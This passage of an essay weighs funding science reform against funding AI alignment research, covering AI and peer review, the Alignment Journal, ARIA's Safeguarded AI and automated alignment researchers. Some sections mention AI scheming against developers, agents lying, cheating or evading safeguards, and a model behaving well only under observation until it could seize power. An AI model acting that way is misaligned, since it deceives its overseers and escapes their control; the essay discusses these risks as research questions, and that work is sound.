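Clancy debated the question with Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher, in *The Great Inflection?* (Clancy and Besiroglu), based on exchanges in spring 2023. They asked what would happen once AI could do the vast majority of human tasks, and defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate, lasting a decade or more. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65%, and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%. Clancy was still sceptical in the 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours.

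Besiroglu thinks adding many digital workers can partly make up for a bottleneck. If AI could do three-quarters of all tasks, ten times as many digital workers might achieve as much as doubling every human input, and companies can add digital workers quickly by buying chips. Clancy replies that people have long automated work, with machines replacing dockworkers and the clerks who did calculations by hand, yet American growth stayed at about 2% a year. Besiroglu answers that each of those machines took over a small part of the economy, whereas AI could take over many tasks at once.

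The 2026 results in mathematics show that Besiroglu was right to expect fast automation of intellectual work. They don't settle the disagreement about bottlenecks, because mathematics doesn't depend on slow steps such as growing cells or recruiting patients.

Besiroglu also argues that investors target whatever is holding the economy back, because fixing it is profitable. As promising drugs pile up, companies and patients will demand faster trials whether or not a philanthropist has funded a campaign. Amodei expects AI to help design better trial systems too. Both may be too hopeful about how readily rules change, and Amodei himself lists nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that worked well but lost much of their impact to regulation or misplaced fears. Still, a donor would probably do more good by funding reforms that offer investors little profit, such as publishing failed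 experiments or maintaining a shared library like Mathlib.

### Signs of strain

AI is already putting pressure on the institutions that sort and check research. Critics often cite two large studies, and The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* cites both. The first, by Hao and colleagues (2026) in *Nature*, covers 41 million papers in the natural sciences. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods, then compared those papers and their authors with the rest. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI research as a whole covered a roughly 5% narrower range of topics, and later papers that built on it cited one another less. The preprint found that AI papers tended to solve known problems rather than raise new ones.

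The study probably exaggerates the career gains, because ambitious scientists at rich universities, who would probably do well anyway, may take up new tools sooner. Most of the papers predate ChatGPT, so the study mainly covers older machine learning, which needs large datasets and so draws scientists towards questions where these already exist. A 5% narrowing is modest, but it would matter if the missing topics were the ones that start new fields, and the study can't show whether they were.

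In the second study, published in *Science*, Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) looked at papers that scientists had posted in three large online repositories before peer review. They inferred from the wording which scientists had started using language models, and found that those scientists' output then rose by between a third and three-fifths, depending on the repository. Polished prose used to be a sign of a better paper, but among papers written with AI it was a sign of a worse one, so an editor who trusts good writing may now pick the weaker work. More encouragingly, the gains in output were largest for people who don't write English as a first language, and AI users cited newer and more varied work, which counts somewhat against the worry that AI narrows science.

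Some evidence suggests that AI makes writing more uniform. Persuasion, an online magazine, describes a study of more than 2,000 college admissions essays in which each extra human essay added more new ideas to the pool than each extra AI essay. Grant applications could also become more uniform. DeepMind warns that if every applicant asks an AI to study the funder's criteria and recent winners, the proposals will reveal less about the applicants' own thinking. Britain's Medical Research Council has brought back interviews for shortlisted applicants, which helps reviewers judge more than the writing but may favour confident, experienced people.

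Other institutions have changed their rules quickly. In May 2026, arXiv, where many physicists and computer scientists post their papers, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI-generated text they obviously haven't checked (Maruccia 2026, TechSpot).

The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, worried that people could now use AI to write papers on important problems without understanding the problem or the field. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. Its *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. Submissions to a similar conference had just risen 66%, and those to ICLR, a big machine-learning conference, had tripled in a year to 60,000.

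STOC 2027 limits each author to five papers, puts authors' names on submissions and makes every submission public. Authors and reviewers may both use AI if they disclose it. Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author personally explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a reviewer may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. That makes sense for a conference where people come to learn from one another, but the quality of a talk is not a good test of whether a theorem is true.

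STOC's public list in November showed 1,665 submissions, twice the previous year's number despite the limit. If three members of the 99-person committee read each paper, every member would have about 50 to read. The organisers call the new rules experiments and promise to keep what works. But they will struggle to tell which rule helped, because every submission faces the same ones. An outside metascientist could have suggested requiring videos from a random half of the authors.

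### Could AI slow science?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think these strains could outweigh the benefits. In *Could AI slow science?*, they compare AI companies and funders to a government that adds lanes to a motorway when the delay is at the toll booth. Scientists can pay attention to only so many papers, so when thousands more appear, they fall back on work that is already famous and overlook unfamiliar ideas.

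They also expect more errors. Most scientists have little training in writing software, and referees rarely look at the code behind a paper. Even before chatbots, mistakes in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. Reviewers of over 400 papers on diagnosing covid with AI found no tool that doctors could use. Businesses fix bugs that annoy customers, but few people gain anything by finding a bug in scientific code, so it can survive for years.

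A third worry is that scientists may keep a bad theory because it predicts well. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could predict the planets' movements accurately by adding more small circles to their orbits. Nobody could have reached the modern view just by improving those predictions. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI model on 10 million planetary orbits, and it learned to predict orbits extremely well without learning the law of gravity.

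Narayanan and Kapoor want more funding for metascience, which gets a fraction of a percent of science funding, and for tools that find errors. They also want universities to stop rewarding researchers for how many papers they publish. Their essay therefore supports reform, though some of its evidence that science is slowing comes from the disputed disruption index.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the essay opens by disputing AI leaders' predictions about curing cancer and doubling lifespans, but then discusses systems very much like the language models of July 2025. The AI leaders were talking about very different future systems. The reader thought the essay was worthwhile but about a different subject.

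Events since then have strengthened the objection, at least for theoretical research. Alpöge says the Riemann proof combined two quite different ideas and that Claude supplied surprising steps, which is hard to describe as prediction without understanding. Lean also removes most of the danger of hidden errors in the proofs it checks. But the argument about attention applies even if AI is good at science. Better AI would produce more papers worth reading, and the people deciding what to fund or which drug to test would have no more time to read them. They could ask AI to choose for them, but then they would need a way to tell whether it chooses well.

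Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore most convincing about the period when people still run science and AI mainly helps them write. Poor incentives could waste much of what AI offers if that period lasts until 2040. But if it ends in 2028, hiring committees won't have time to change their habits, and it may hardly matter whether they do.

### Desk fields and laboratory fields

The table repeats the earlier calculation for three kinds of project. In it, AI does the desk work 20 times faster, and reform halves the time everything else takes. Each figure is a project's speed compared with no AI and no reform. The shares of desk work are invented.

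| Share of desk work | Reform alone | AI alone | AI and reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (such as theoretical computer science) | 1.03 | 10 | 14 |
| 60% (such as laboratory biology) | 1.25 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| 20% (such as late-stage drug trials) | 1.67 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

In mathematics and theoretical computer science, AI does nearly everything a general reform could do, and much sooner. The useful reforms left are narrow: better checking tools, credit for explanation, and ways to choose among more results than anyone can read. In late-stage drug trials, reform alone does more good than AI alone, so a donor could support such reform without having any view about AI.

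Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that fields are safer from AI the more they rely on observation rather than deduction. It mentions an OpenAI researcher who used a great deal of computing power trying to develop a realistic quantum theory of gravity and failed. Amodei makes a similar point about particle physicists, who have plenty of clever theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them. More theories from AI would therefore not help them much, but they might benefit from a reform that got the next accelerator built five years sooner.

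Much of social science depends on slow events, even though it looks like desk work. AI could analyse a deworming trial in minutes. If the original team had published the details that GiveWell needed months of correspondence to obtain, the analysis could include those too. But economists would still have to wait for the children to grow up to learn whether deworming raises adult incomes.

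## Can science reform make alignment research itself better?

Alignment researchers can often train a small model and test it within a day. They find it harder to decide what the result means, because nobody has yet had to control an AI system far more capable than people, and researchers disagree about which experiments on today's models bear on that problem. Better ways of choosing, checking and publishing research might therefore help the field a lot. If so, science reform and alignment partly overlap as causes, since a donor could pay to reform alignment research.

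### Can officials recognise a solution?

Nate Soares doubts that an institution could tell a real solution to alignment from a false one. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations working on alignment. He imagines that governments have halted AI progress and must decide which teams may continue. One team reports that its model rarely says anything offensive. Another has tests showing that its model can't yet deceive people. Others plan to have a bureaucracy of AIs solve alignment, or to give AIs incentives to report one another. Officials have no theory of how these systems think that they could use to judge the proposals. The teams keenest to proceed have the money and status, and a regulator who can't say exactly what is missing will find it hard to keep refusing them.

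Soares thinks officials might cope if AI were a more mature science. Teams would first have to show that they understood existing models. For example, they might hand-write a small program to do something that previously required training a network, or predict a model's strange failures before anyone had seen them. Officials could then follow the consensus among people who had passed such tests.

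Soares doesn't expect this to happen in time, and he thinks progress towards it would be dangerous. Researchers who can see how a model works can also see where it is inefficient, so he expects them to make AI more capable before they make it safer. A theory could also pass every laboratory test and then fail the first time an AI had a real chance to seize power. Newton's mechanics, for example, made superb predictions for two centuries but is inaccurate near the speed of light. Soares would rather the world stopped building more capable AI.

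But much alignment research is easier to check than this. If someone claims that a training method makes a model more honest, other researchers can repeat the training and test the model in situations the inventor didn't choose. Biologists judge similar claims fairly well. Soares's objection is strongest when neither experiment nor proof can settle a question, such as whether a model that behaves well under observation would still behave well if it could overpower its observers. Better peer review would help only a little with that question, though it would help a lot with the claim about honesty.

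### Easy problems and short grants

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks his field has mostly chosen the wrong problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares his colleagues to a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight, where he can see.

In Wentworth's main example, two newcomers get a few months of funding. Alice studies how to make an AI reveal what it knows, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy work. Bob studies how people could supervise AIs by having them debate each other, and he produces modest results. Funders renew Bob's grant, though Wentworth thinks Bob is no closer to solving anything that matters. The funders can easily see that Bob has made progress on something, but they can't measure whether it makes anyone safer.

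Wentworth thinks AI companies select ideas in a similar way, because a chief executive who wants to win the race to powerful AI will prefer a safety expert whose views seem to permit racing. He also thinks researchers flinch from a hard problem within seconds of seeing no way to approach it and then find reasons to work on something easier.

The story about Alice and Bob closely resembles the complaint that short NIH grants reward safe projects, but Wentworth's remedy is mostly about recruitment. He blames student clubs linked to effective altruism for bringing in ordinary science undergraduates, and wants to recruit people with roughly the technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist. He would also like them to form a community largely separate from the existing field.

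A reviewer of the post on LessWrong later replied that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of recent recruits, and that it is often correct to choose problems people can make progress on. The reviewer added that most work in any field is poor. Another reviewer found the account of flinching insightful, but thought researchers with good taste could do excellent work by following their curiosity.

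The history of AI supports the critics to some extent. Many academics ignored GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, because making a model bigger wasn't a new idea. Scaling up looked like an easy problem, but it led to ChatGPT. Several ambitious theories of alignment from the 2010s have produced little. A funder could reasonably hedge by funding a few strong theorists for several years without demanding results, while still supporting shorter projects. Some alignment grants last only six months, so newcomers have to start writing the next application soon after they begin.

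### A field that mostly talks to itself

Alignment researchers increasingly work at companies and non-profits rather than universities. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes how they have come to train, fund and publish one another with little outside scrutiny. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked some of them why they didn't submit to ordinary machine-learning venues, they said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy.

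A few funders with similar views support much of the field. Coefficient Giving alone has spent more than $205 million on preparing for transformative AI since January 2024. (It is also the main funder of the magazine Transformer, which discloses this.) Critics think this concentration of funding helps research fashions spread. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (trying to work out what the parts of a network do) to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Academics who study language models complain that newcomers rediscover existing methods.

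One group of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its developers, to the ape-language research of 50 years ago. In both cases, a small group hoped or feared that it would find something and risked reading too much into ambiguous behaviour. Registered reports could help, because researchers would have to say in advance what would count as scheming.

Companies may also filter what their researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for implications that would make the company look bad. Researchers learned to avoid projects they might not be allowed to publish. A former researcher at the company also said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. If this is typical, outsiders see a biased sample of what companies know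 about their own models.

Researchers defend their informal habits mainly by pointing to speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Peer review in computer science is also often bad, and some overworked referees hand the job to ChatGPT. On LessWrong, a researcher can get detailed criticism much sooner. So making everyone submit to existing conferences wouldn't be a good solution. But speed doesn't justify letting a communications department decide which findings to release.

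### Standards of proof

Better checking could also make science slower to reach agreement, which might be dangerous if AI improves quickly. A 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra's blog about AI, compares science to a court. A judge excludes rumours even though some are true, and scientists similarly set aside arguments that might persuade a careful individual. In 1896 Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming that carbon dioxide from human activity would cause, but scientists took about 80 more years to reach even a rough consensus.

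AI is changing too fast for randomised trials to keep up. A trial by METR found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to study tools from late 2025, some programmers dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on, because they didn't want to risk having to do their normal work without AI. As a result, the experiment couldn't measure how much the tools had improved.

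The post nevertheless defends science's caution. It is sympathetic to an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. If governments relaxed their standards of evidence, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write good AI rules. The post also treats the speed of AI development as a reason for hope. People no longer have to speculate about whether developers will build AI agents and connect them to the internet, and there are thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating or evading safeguards. Scientists can study these now, and may agree on enough to justify serious technical standards.

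That makes quick, careful testing of dangerous behaviour especially valuable. A reform that added a year of refereeing would do more harm than good here, even if it made each paper more reliable.

### A journal that pays its referees

The new Alignment Journal is trying to combine the thoroughness of a good journal with a speed closer to a forum's. Its managing editors are the physicist Jess Riedel and the AI researcher Dan MacKinlay. A submission must make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, such as a theorem or a precise argument that could turn out to be wrong. The editors want more negative results, including refutations and attempts that failed for a reason the researcher can explain, so Alice in Wentworth's story would have something to publish.

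In April 2026 the Alignment Journal set out plans to pay referees roughly $500 to $2,000 for each review. One proposed scale starts at $100 plus $20 a page, and doubles this for an excellent review. Referees also get $100 for each week they save from a four-week deadline. Each accepted paper will come with a "reviewer abstract", a public summary by a referee of its strengths, its weaknesses and who should read it. Writing one earns another $300. A referee who did all this for a 20-page paper, two weeks early, would receive:

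2 × ($100 + 20 × $20) + 2 × $100 + $300 = $1,500

The editors think an average of $3,000 per paper is reasonable, because a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. The reviewer abstract also makes better use of the referees' work, because in ordinary confidential review readers learn only that a paper was accepted.

The organisers tried a cheaper version for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, at about $850 per paper. Referees sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer authors afterwards. Authors and referees argued over the abstracts much less than the organisers had feared. The pilot had no comparison group of unpaid referees, so it can't separate the effect of payment from that of the conference's deadlines.

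The journal's organisers are less keen on some standard reforms. They told readers who asked that they didn't yet plan to publish replications of experiments. They also gave low priority to registered reports, because they expected publication bias to be a smaller problem in theoretical work. That is reasonable for theorems, but the journal also invites rigorous experiments on misbehaviour in leading AI models, and the comparison with ape-language research suggests that registered reports would be useful there.

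Speculative philosophy is a harder case, though the hardest questions Soares and Wentworth raise may need it. Riedel sees no point in a journal that excludes the work that matters most, but wants to know whether referees could improve such work and whether their approval would be credible.

The journal may also share some of the field's insularity. Its funding comes from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its advisers include Paul Christiano, who attended GiveWell's 2012 meeting. But its senior editors include professors of neuroscience, statistics and engineering, and anyone can volunteer on its website to referee a paper. In autumn 2026 it began inviting selected papers and planned to open to everyone in October, so it is too early to say whether it improves research.

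### ARIA changes direction

David Dalrymple, another guest at the 2012 meeting, designed *Safeguarded AI*, one of the largest public programmes in the field. It aims to attach mathematical guarantees to what AI produces. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which gives programme directors DARPA-style freedom, is spending £59 million on the programme.

Suppose an AI system will control a power grid. People and AI first build a mathematical model of the grid, then write a specification, such as an upper limit on the chance of a blackout. The AI must supply a certificate, a mathematical object that proves the system meets the specification. One kind is a formula that gives a number for how far the grid is from balance. If a simple checker can confirm that this number always falls, the grid must settle down, and nobody has to simulate every disturbance. Checking the formula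 is much easier than finding it, which may be very hard.

The guarantee is only as good as the model and the specification. If the model leaves out a way for the grid to fail, a perfect proof won't prevent that failure. People still have to examine these assumptions, and one part of the programme is meant to help.

Dalrymple's original plan, from early 2024, had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to use the tools, and real-world applications. ARIA intended to give £18 million to one non-profit for the machine learning, and paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals. Dalrymple hoped that showing the approach worked would build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verified its output.

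General-purpose AI improved faster than expected. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the agency would stop investing in specialised AI and instead expand the tools for the next generation of models to use. ARIA later cancelled a planned round of applications in areas such as energy because it no longer believed developers might keep the riskiest AI from the public.

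Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, published a new plan in May 2026. *Safeguarded AI* explains that the £18 million has moved to the tools and that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. A call for proposals that month invited some teams to build and verify critical software and others to attack it.

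This shows the value of one part of the ARPA model. A director could change course within two years, whereas a scientist with an ordinary five-year grant might have carried on with an outdated plan. It also shows how hard it is to plan even fast research while AI is improving. The new goal is useful, but it is far from getting the world to release AI only through gatekeepers, and is closer to the outside defences that Nielsen favours. The programme ends in late 2027, and its tools are still unfinished.

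### Money for outsiders

The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is more like a conventional grant programme. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Staff invited 101 of the applicants to submit full proposals and helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a board then selected 60. The fund launched in July 2025 and announced the awards in early 2026, which is faster than many NIH grants but much slower than a scheme that decides in days.

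The fund's main contribution to reform may be bringing in outsiders. The winners include economists from Yale and MIT, who will study how rules and incentives could control AI systems, and physicists from Stanford, who want to make the results of training more predictable. This partly answers both Wentworth's call for better-trained recruits and the complaint about insularity. However, OpenAI provides £5.6 million of the £27 million, and Anthropic and Microsoft also contribute, so the fund needs to show that it will support research that embarrasses them.

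Focused research organisations have played a smaller role in alignment. Like one of these organisations, ARIA's toolkit project has a defined product, a public release and an end date, but many teams are building it instead of one. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at UK AISI, has co-founded Resolution, a non-profit that relies heavily on automation to pursue several kinds of alignment research at once. If it works, the field will have many more results to evaluate.

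### Judging research that AI produces

AI agents can already do some alignment research better than people working for a few hours. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten common faults, including deception and flattery, to fix in small AI models. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them and learned from one another's scores.

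For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that rose from 60% to 80% closed half the gap and scored 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores before taking a root. Scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 average 0.33, but their geometric mean is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on two tests and neglecting the third.

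Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest between the researchers and the agents.

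The experiment used several science reforms on a small scale. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, which the system froze so that the agent couldn't revise it to fit the result. A second AI compared the paper with the code and rejected any method that the paper misdescribed. A hidden test checked whether improvements carried over to situations the agents hadn't trained for. For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on this test. A programmer can require AI agents to preregister their work immediately, whereas the practice takes years to spread among psychologists.

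People can't check everything by hand at this scale. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the equipment for training, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960. At the Alignment Journal's rate of $3,000 per paper, human referees would charge $450,000 to review 150 methods. Reviewing only the winner would still cost about three times as much as running the agents. Mirror, a new journal on interpretability, already publishes research that AI systems conceived, carried out and wrote up.

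AI can do some of the refereeing too. The Alignment Journal reviewed the evidence for this when planning its own tools. In one trial, the major AI conference AAAI-26 gave each of 22,977 submissions one AI review, for less than $1 per paper. Survey respondents rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, including spotting technical errors. But 49.4% of reviewers said the AI had missed things that people would catch, and it was weak at judging a paper's novelty and importance.

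Another conference, ICLR 2025, used AI to suggest improvements to more than 20,000 randomly chosen human reviews. About 27% of the reviewers who got suggestions revised their reviews, and people who compared the versions blind preferred the new one 89% of the time. This is unusually good evidence for a reform, though it doesn't show that the better reviews led to better science.

An AI referee is most useful when it finds a specific error, because an expert can check the claim. If it reports no problems, nobody knows whether the paper is sound or the referee missed something. The risk of a missed error is greater when the same model does the research and the checking, as Claude Opus 4.8 did for Chen and colleagues, because the model may overlook the same errors both times. The Alignment Journal plans to show referees an AI report only after they have submitted their own, so that they form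 an independent opinion.

Chen and colleagues deliberately chose faults that existing tests can measure. They left out problems such as how people can supervise an AI that knows more than they do, because flawed human judgement might let errors pass. If agents make only the measurable work easier, they could worsen the streetlight effect Wentworth describes, in which researchers favour problems that are easy to work on over those that matter more. Funders may need to direct more of their human researchers' time to deciding what to measure, and to problems for which no good test exists.

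### Which reforms carry over?

Alignment research has nearly the opposite problems from medical research. NIH applicants wait too long for money and write too much to get it, while alignment researchers often publish online before any outsider has checked their work. Reforms meant to make medical research faster and less formal would therefore not fix much of what is wrong with alignment research.

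Paying for careful reviews, publishing failed attempts, committing to research plans in advance and giving a good programme director real discretion all carry over well to alignment research. A single funder or journal can introduce any of these within about a year, which matters if transformative AI is near. Long grants suit a few theorists working on the hardest problems, but they are a poor choice for most projects if Kokotajlo's forecasts are right.

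Grant lotteries are less useful. The Alignment Project could have drawn lots among its borderline applicants, but its 101 finalists were too few to show much about whether the lottery selected better research. Reforms to university hiring would also do little for people who work at Anthropic or a non-profit. The equivalent for them would be a company's promise to let its staff publish safety results that make it look bad, and the NSF's new metascience office has no power over that.

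General reform helps alignment research indirectly. A new journal with a few dozen papers can use the results of ICLR's experiment on 20,000 reviews, which it could never have run itself. ARIA's tools build on decades of work on proof-checking software, which a focused research organisation now helps develop. But these benefits are small, because most science reform is about medicine, universities and government grants. A reform that made every field 1% more productive would make alignment research only 1% more productive. For $1 million, a donor could instead pay referees to examine more than 330 alignment papers at the journal's expected rate. The faults of alignment research are therefore a good reason to reform that field, but only a weak reason to fund science reform in general.

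## Where does an extra dollar or an extra person do more good?

A LessWrong writer who wasn't a scientist was daydreaming when they asked how to spend $100 million on fixing science. They made no proposals of their own. They thought a policy analyst would start with a cost-benefit analysis, which they might try some day. They let readers choose between spending the money right away and investing it to spend about $4 million a year forever.

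The post doesn't mention AI, but AI timelines matter a great deal to that choice. An endowment that started in 2027 would have paid out only $40 million by the end of 2036. Kokotajlo's March forecast gives a 24% chance that AI won't have matched top experts by then. Nielsen and Qiu's *Unusual social processes that could be (or are being) trialled today* includes an even slower idea, grants that support a project for 100 years. Either plan would suit a donor who is confident that people will still be running science in 2080, but a donor who is less sure would do better to spend the money sooner.

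A hundred million dollars would also be a much larger addition to science reform funding than to AI safety funding. At the costs Karnofsky gives, it would fund a good science policy organisation for three to seven years. It is almost five times what Coefficient Giving gave to speed up science and technology between 2021 and March 2025. In August 2026 alone, the same funder committed $352 million to AI safety.

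### Money and people in each field

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, including policy work and training as well as alignment research, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) puts the organization's commitments to technical safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion in 2026. Six months earlier, in March, its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) had warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026.

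Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders. Their figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, though some of the money is counted twice because funders give through one another. Several numbers are guesses, and the totals leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety research.

Science reform gets far less private money than AI safety. The Arnold Foundation put more than $60 million into metascience from 2012 onwards. Coefficient Giving's Abundance and Growth Fund will spend at least $120 million over three years (Berger and Reid, 2025, *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund*), but it also pays for work on housing, energy and the cost of living. Before the fund existed, Open Philanthropy had given nearly $27 million to housing reform and just over $20 million to science and innovation. If the fund keeps those proportions,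 about $17 million a year would go to science and innovation, around 1% of what donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

Staffing is similarly lopsided. Manifund counts 43 Coefficient Giving grant staff on teams that focus on AI. Four people joined Clancy's growth team in 2025, one of them a part-time volunteer, and they also cover housing and energy.

AI safety is no longer the more neglected of the two causes in terms of money. A common rule of thumb is that each doubling of a field's budget does about the same amount of good, so the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total budget. By that rule, a dollar for AI safety now does about a two-hundredth of the good it did in 2017. This holds only if nothing else has changed, but researchers in 2017 had no powerful language models to test. Coefficient Giving found in early 2025 that better AI was making safety experiments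 more useful.

The amount of spending each field is trying to influence also matters. Cari Tuna, one of Coefficient Giving's main funders, points out in Forbes India's *Change agents* that hundreds of billions of dollars are going into making AI more capable. Safety donors spend less than 1% of that. The $17 million assumed for science and innovation is about 0.005% of the $360 billion the world spends on science. Science reform looks more neglected by this measure too, although the American and British governments now run their own metascience programmes.

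### A comparison in lives

A cost-benefit analysis can give only a rough estimate here. At Clancy's illustrative rate, spending $100 million would make science 1% more effective for a year. That would be like adding $3.6 billion of research, worth $252 billion at $70 of benefit per dollar.

If saving a life is worth $5 million, the $252 billion is worth about 50,000 lives. The $5 million figure fits Clancy's units, in which a year of healthy life is worth $100,000 (a 1% raise for 200 people earning $50,000 each), so $5 million equals 50 healthy years.

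About 8 billion people are alive now. Alignment research would save as many of them, on average, if it cut the chance that everyone dies by 6.3 in a million:

8 billion × 0.0000063 ≈ 50,000

That is the break-even point. If $100 million of alignment research lowers the risk by more than this, it does more good than the science reform. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Starting value | Changed to | Science reform's benefit, in lives | Break-even cut in extinction risk |
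|---|---|---|---|---|
| All as above | – | – | 50,000 | 6.3 in a million |
| Improvement in science | 1% | 0.1% | 5,000 | 0.6 in a million |
| How long the improvement lasts | 1 year | 10 years | 504,000 | 63 in a million |
| Benefit per dollar of science | $70 | $331 (Clancy's simpler model) | 238,000 | 30 in a million |
| Value of a life | $5 million | $10 million | 25,000 | 3.2 in a million |
| Chance that the reform is in time | 100% | 50% | 25,000 | 3.2 in a million |
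| Chance that the reform is in time | 100% | 20% | 10,000 | 1.3 in a million |
| Lives lost in an extinction | 8 billion | 800 billion, counting future people | 50,000 | 0.06 in a million |

The 50% and 20% are the range suggested earlier for a reform that takes ten years to work. They account only for the delay before the reform works, because Clancy's $70 already accounts for the delay before discoveries reach people. If the yearly chance of upheaval were 5% instead of his 2%, the benefit would fall to roughly 2,000 lives and the break-even point to about 0.24 in a million.

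The size of the improvement is the weakest input, since Clancy made up the rate behind it. How long the improvement lasts could shift the estimate just as much in the other direction. Journals didn't drop registered reports when the first grants to promote them ran out, so a successful reform could easily outlast its funding by ten years.

The starting values also slightly understate the benefits of alignment. Most of the people who benefit from this year's science in Clancy's model haven't been born yet, whereas the 8 billion people counted for alignment are all alive today. Anyone who counts future people for science should count at least some for alignment too.

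### What does $100 million of alignment research achieve?

Nobody can show whether it reaches 6 in a million. Grantmakers in AI safety rarely try to estimate it. According to 80,000 Hours, they rely mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and how similar grants turned out, and save their calculations for smaller questions, such as how many people will attend a conference.

80,000 Hours guesses that donors had given AI safety less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026. For the average $100 million of that to reach the break-even point, all the giving together must have cut the risk of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points.

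Many people in the field would consider that break-even point easy to reach. Suppose someone thinks that AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone and that donors have removed a hundredth of that risk. The total reduction is then 0.1 percentage points, which works out to 20 in a million for each $100 million spent, three times the break-even point. That figure is an average, though, and if the next $100 million does a quarter as much good, it reduces the risk by 5 in a million and science reform does slightly more good.

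Alignment research could also do harm by speeding up dangerous AI, as Nielsen fears. If a $100 million programme has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 20 in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected reduction is only 4 in a million. A donor's view on how likely this harm is can therefore decide which field looks better, even if their timelines stay the same.

Donors can show that alignment research has grown. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows. It now trains about 100 at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. This is good evidence that the grant produced researchers, but it doesn't show whether they have made anyone safer, just as a rise in honest psychology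 papers doesn't show how many patients got better.

Coefficient Giving has a numerical test for its health and wellbeing grants. It aimed for each dollar to do at least 2,000 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000, and this year it lowered that bar to 1,000 times. Clancy's rate is about 2,500 times. If the work has a 50% chance of being in time, the rate falls to about 1,250, which passes only the new bar. If the chance is 20%, the rate falls to about 500, which fails both.

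AI safety grants don't have to pass this test. 80,000 Hours reasons that Coefficient Giving wouldn't make them if it thought they were much less effective. That is probably true, but it is only evidence of what the funder believes.

### Does AI safety lack money or people?

The answer has changed several times. When Open Philanthropy started funding the field in 2015, it found too few people and too little idea of what they should work on. Some years later Peter Favaloro, who made its technical safety grants, admitted that Open Philanthropy had too few grantmakers, but he had also been surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. By early 2025 Coefficient Giving thought there were enough good research directions but not enough funding or talent. In September 2026 it said that its giving was limited mainly by its own staff's time, and that there were more promising projects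 than people to work on them.

Very few people decide where AI safety grants go. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that there were 30 to 60 of them worldwide. Manifund lists one fund that expects to give away $40 million this year with about one full-time staff member.

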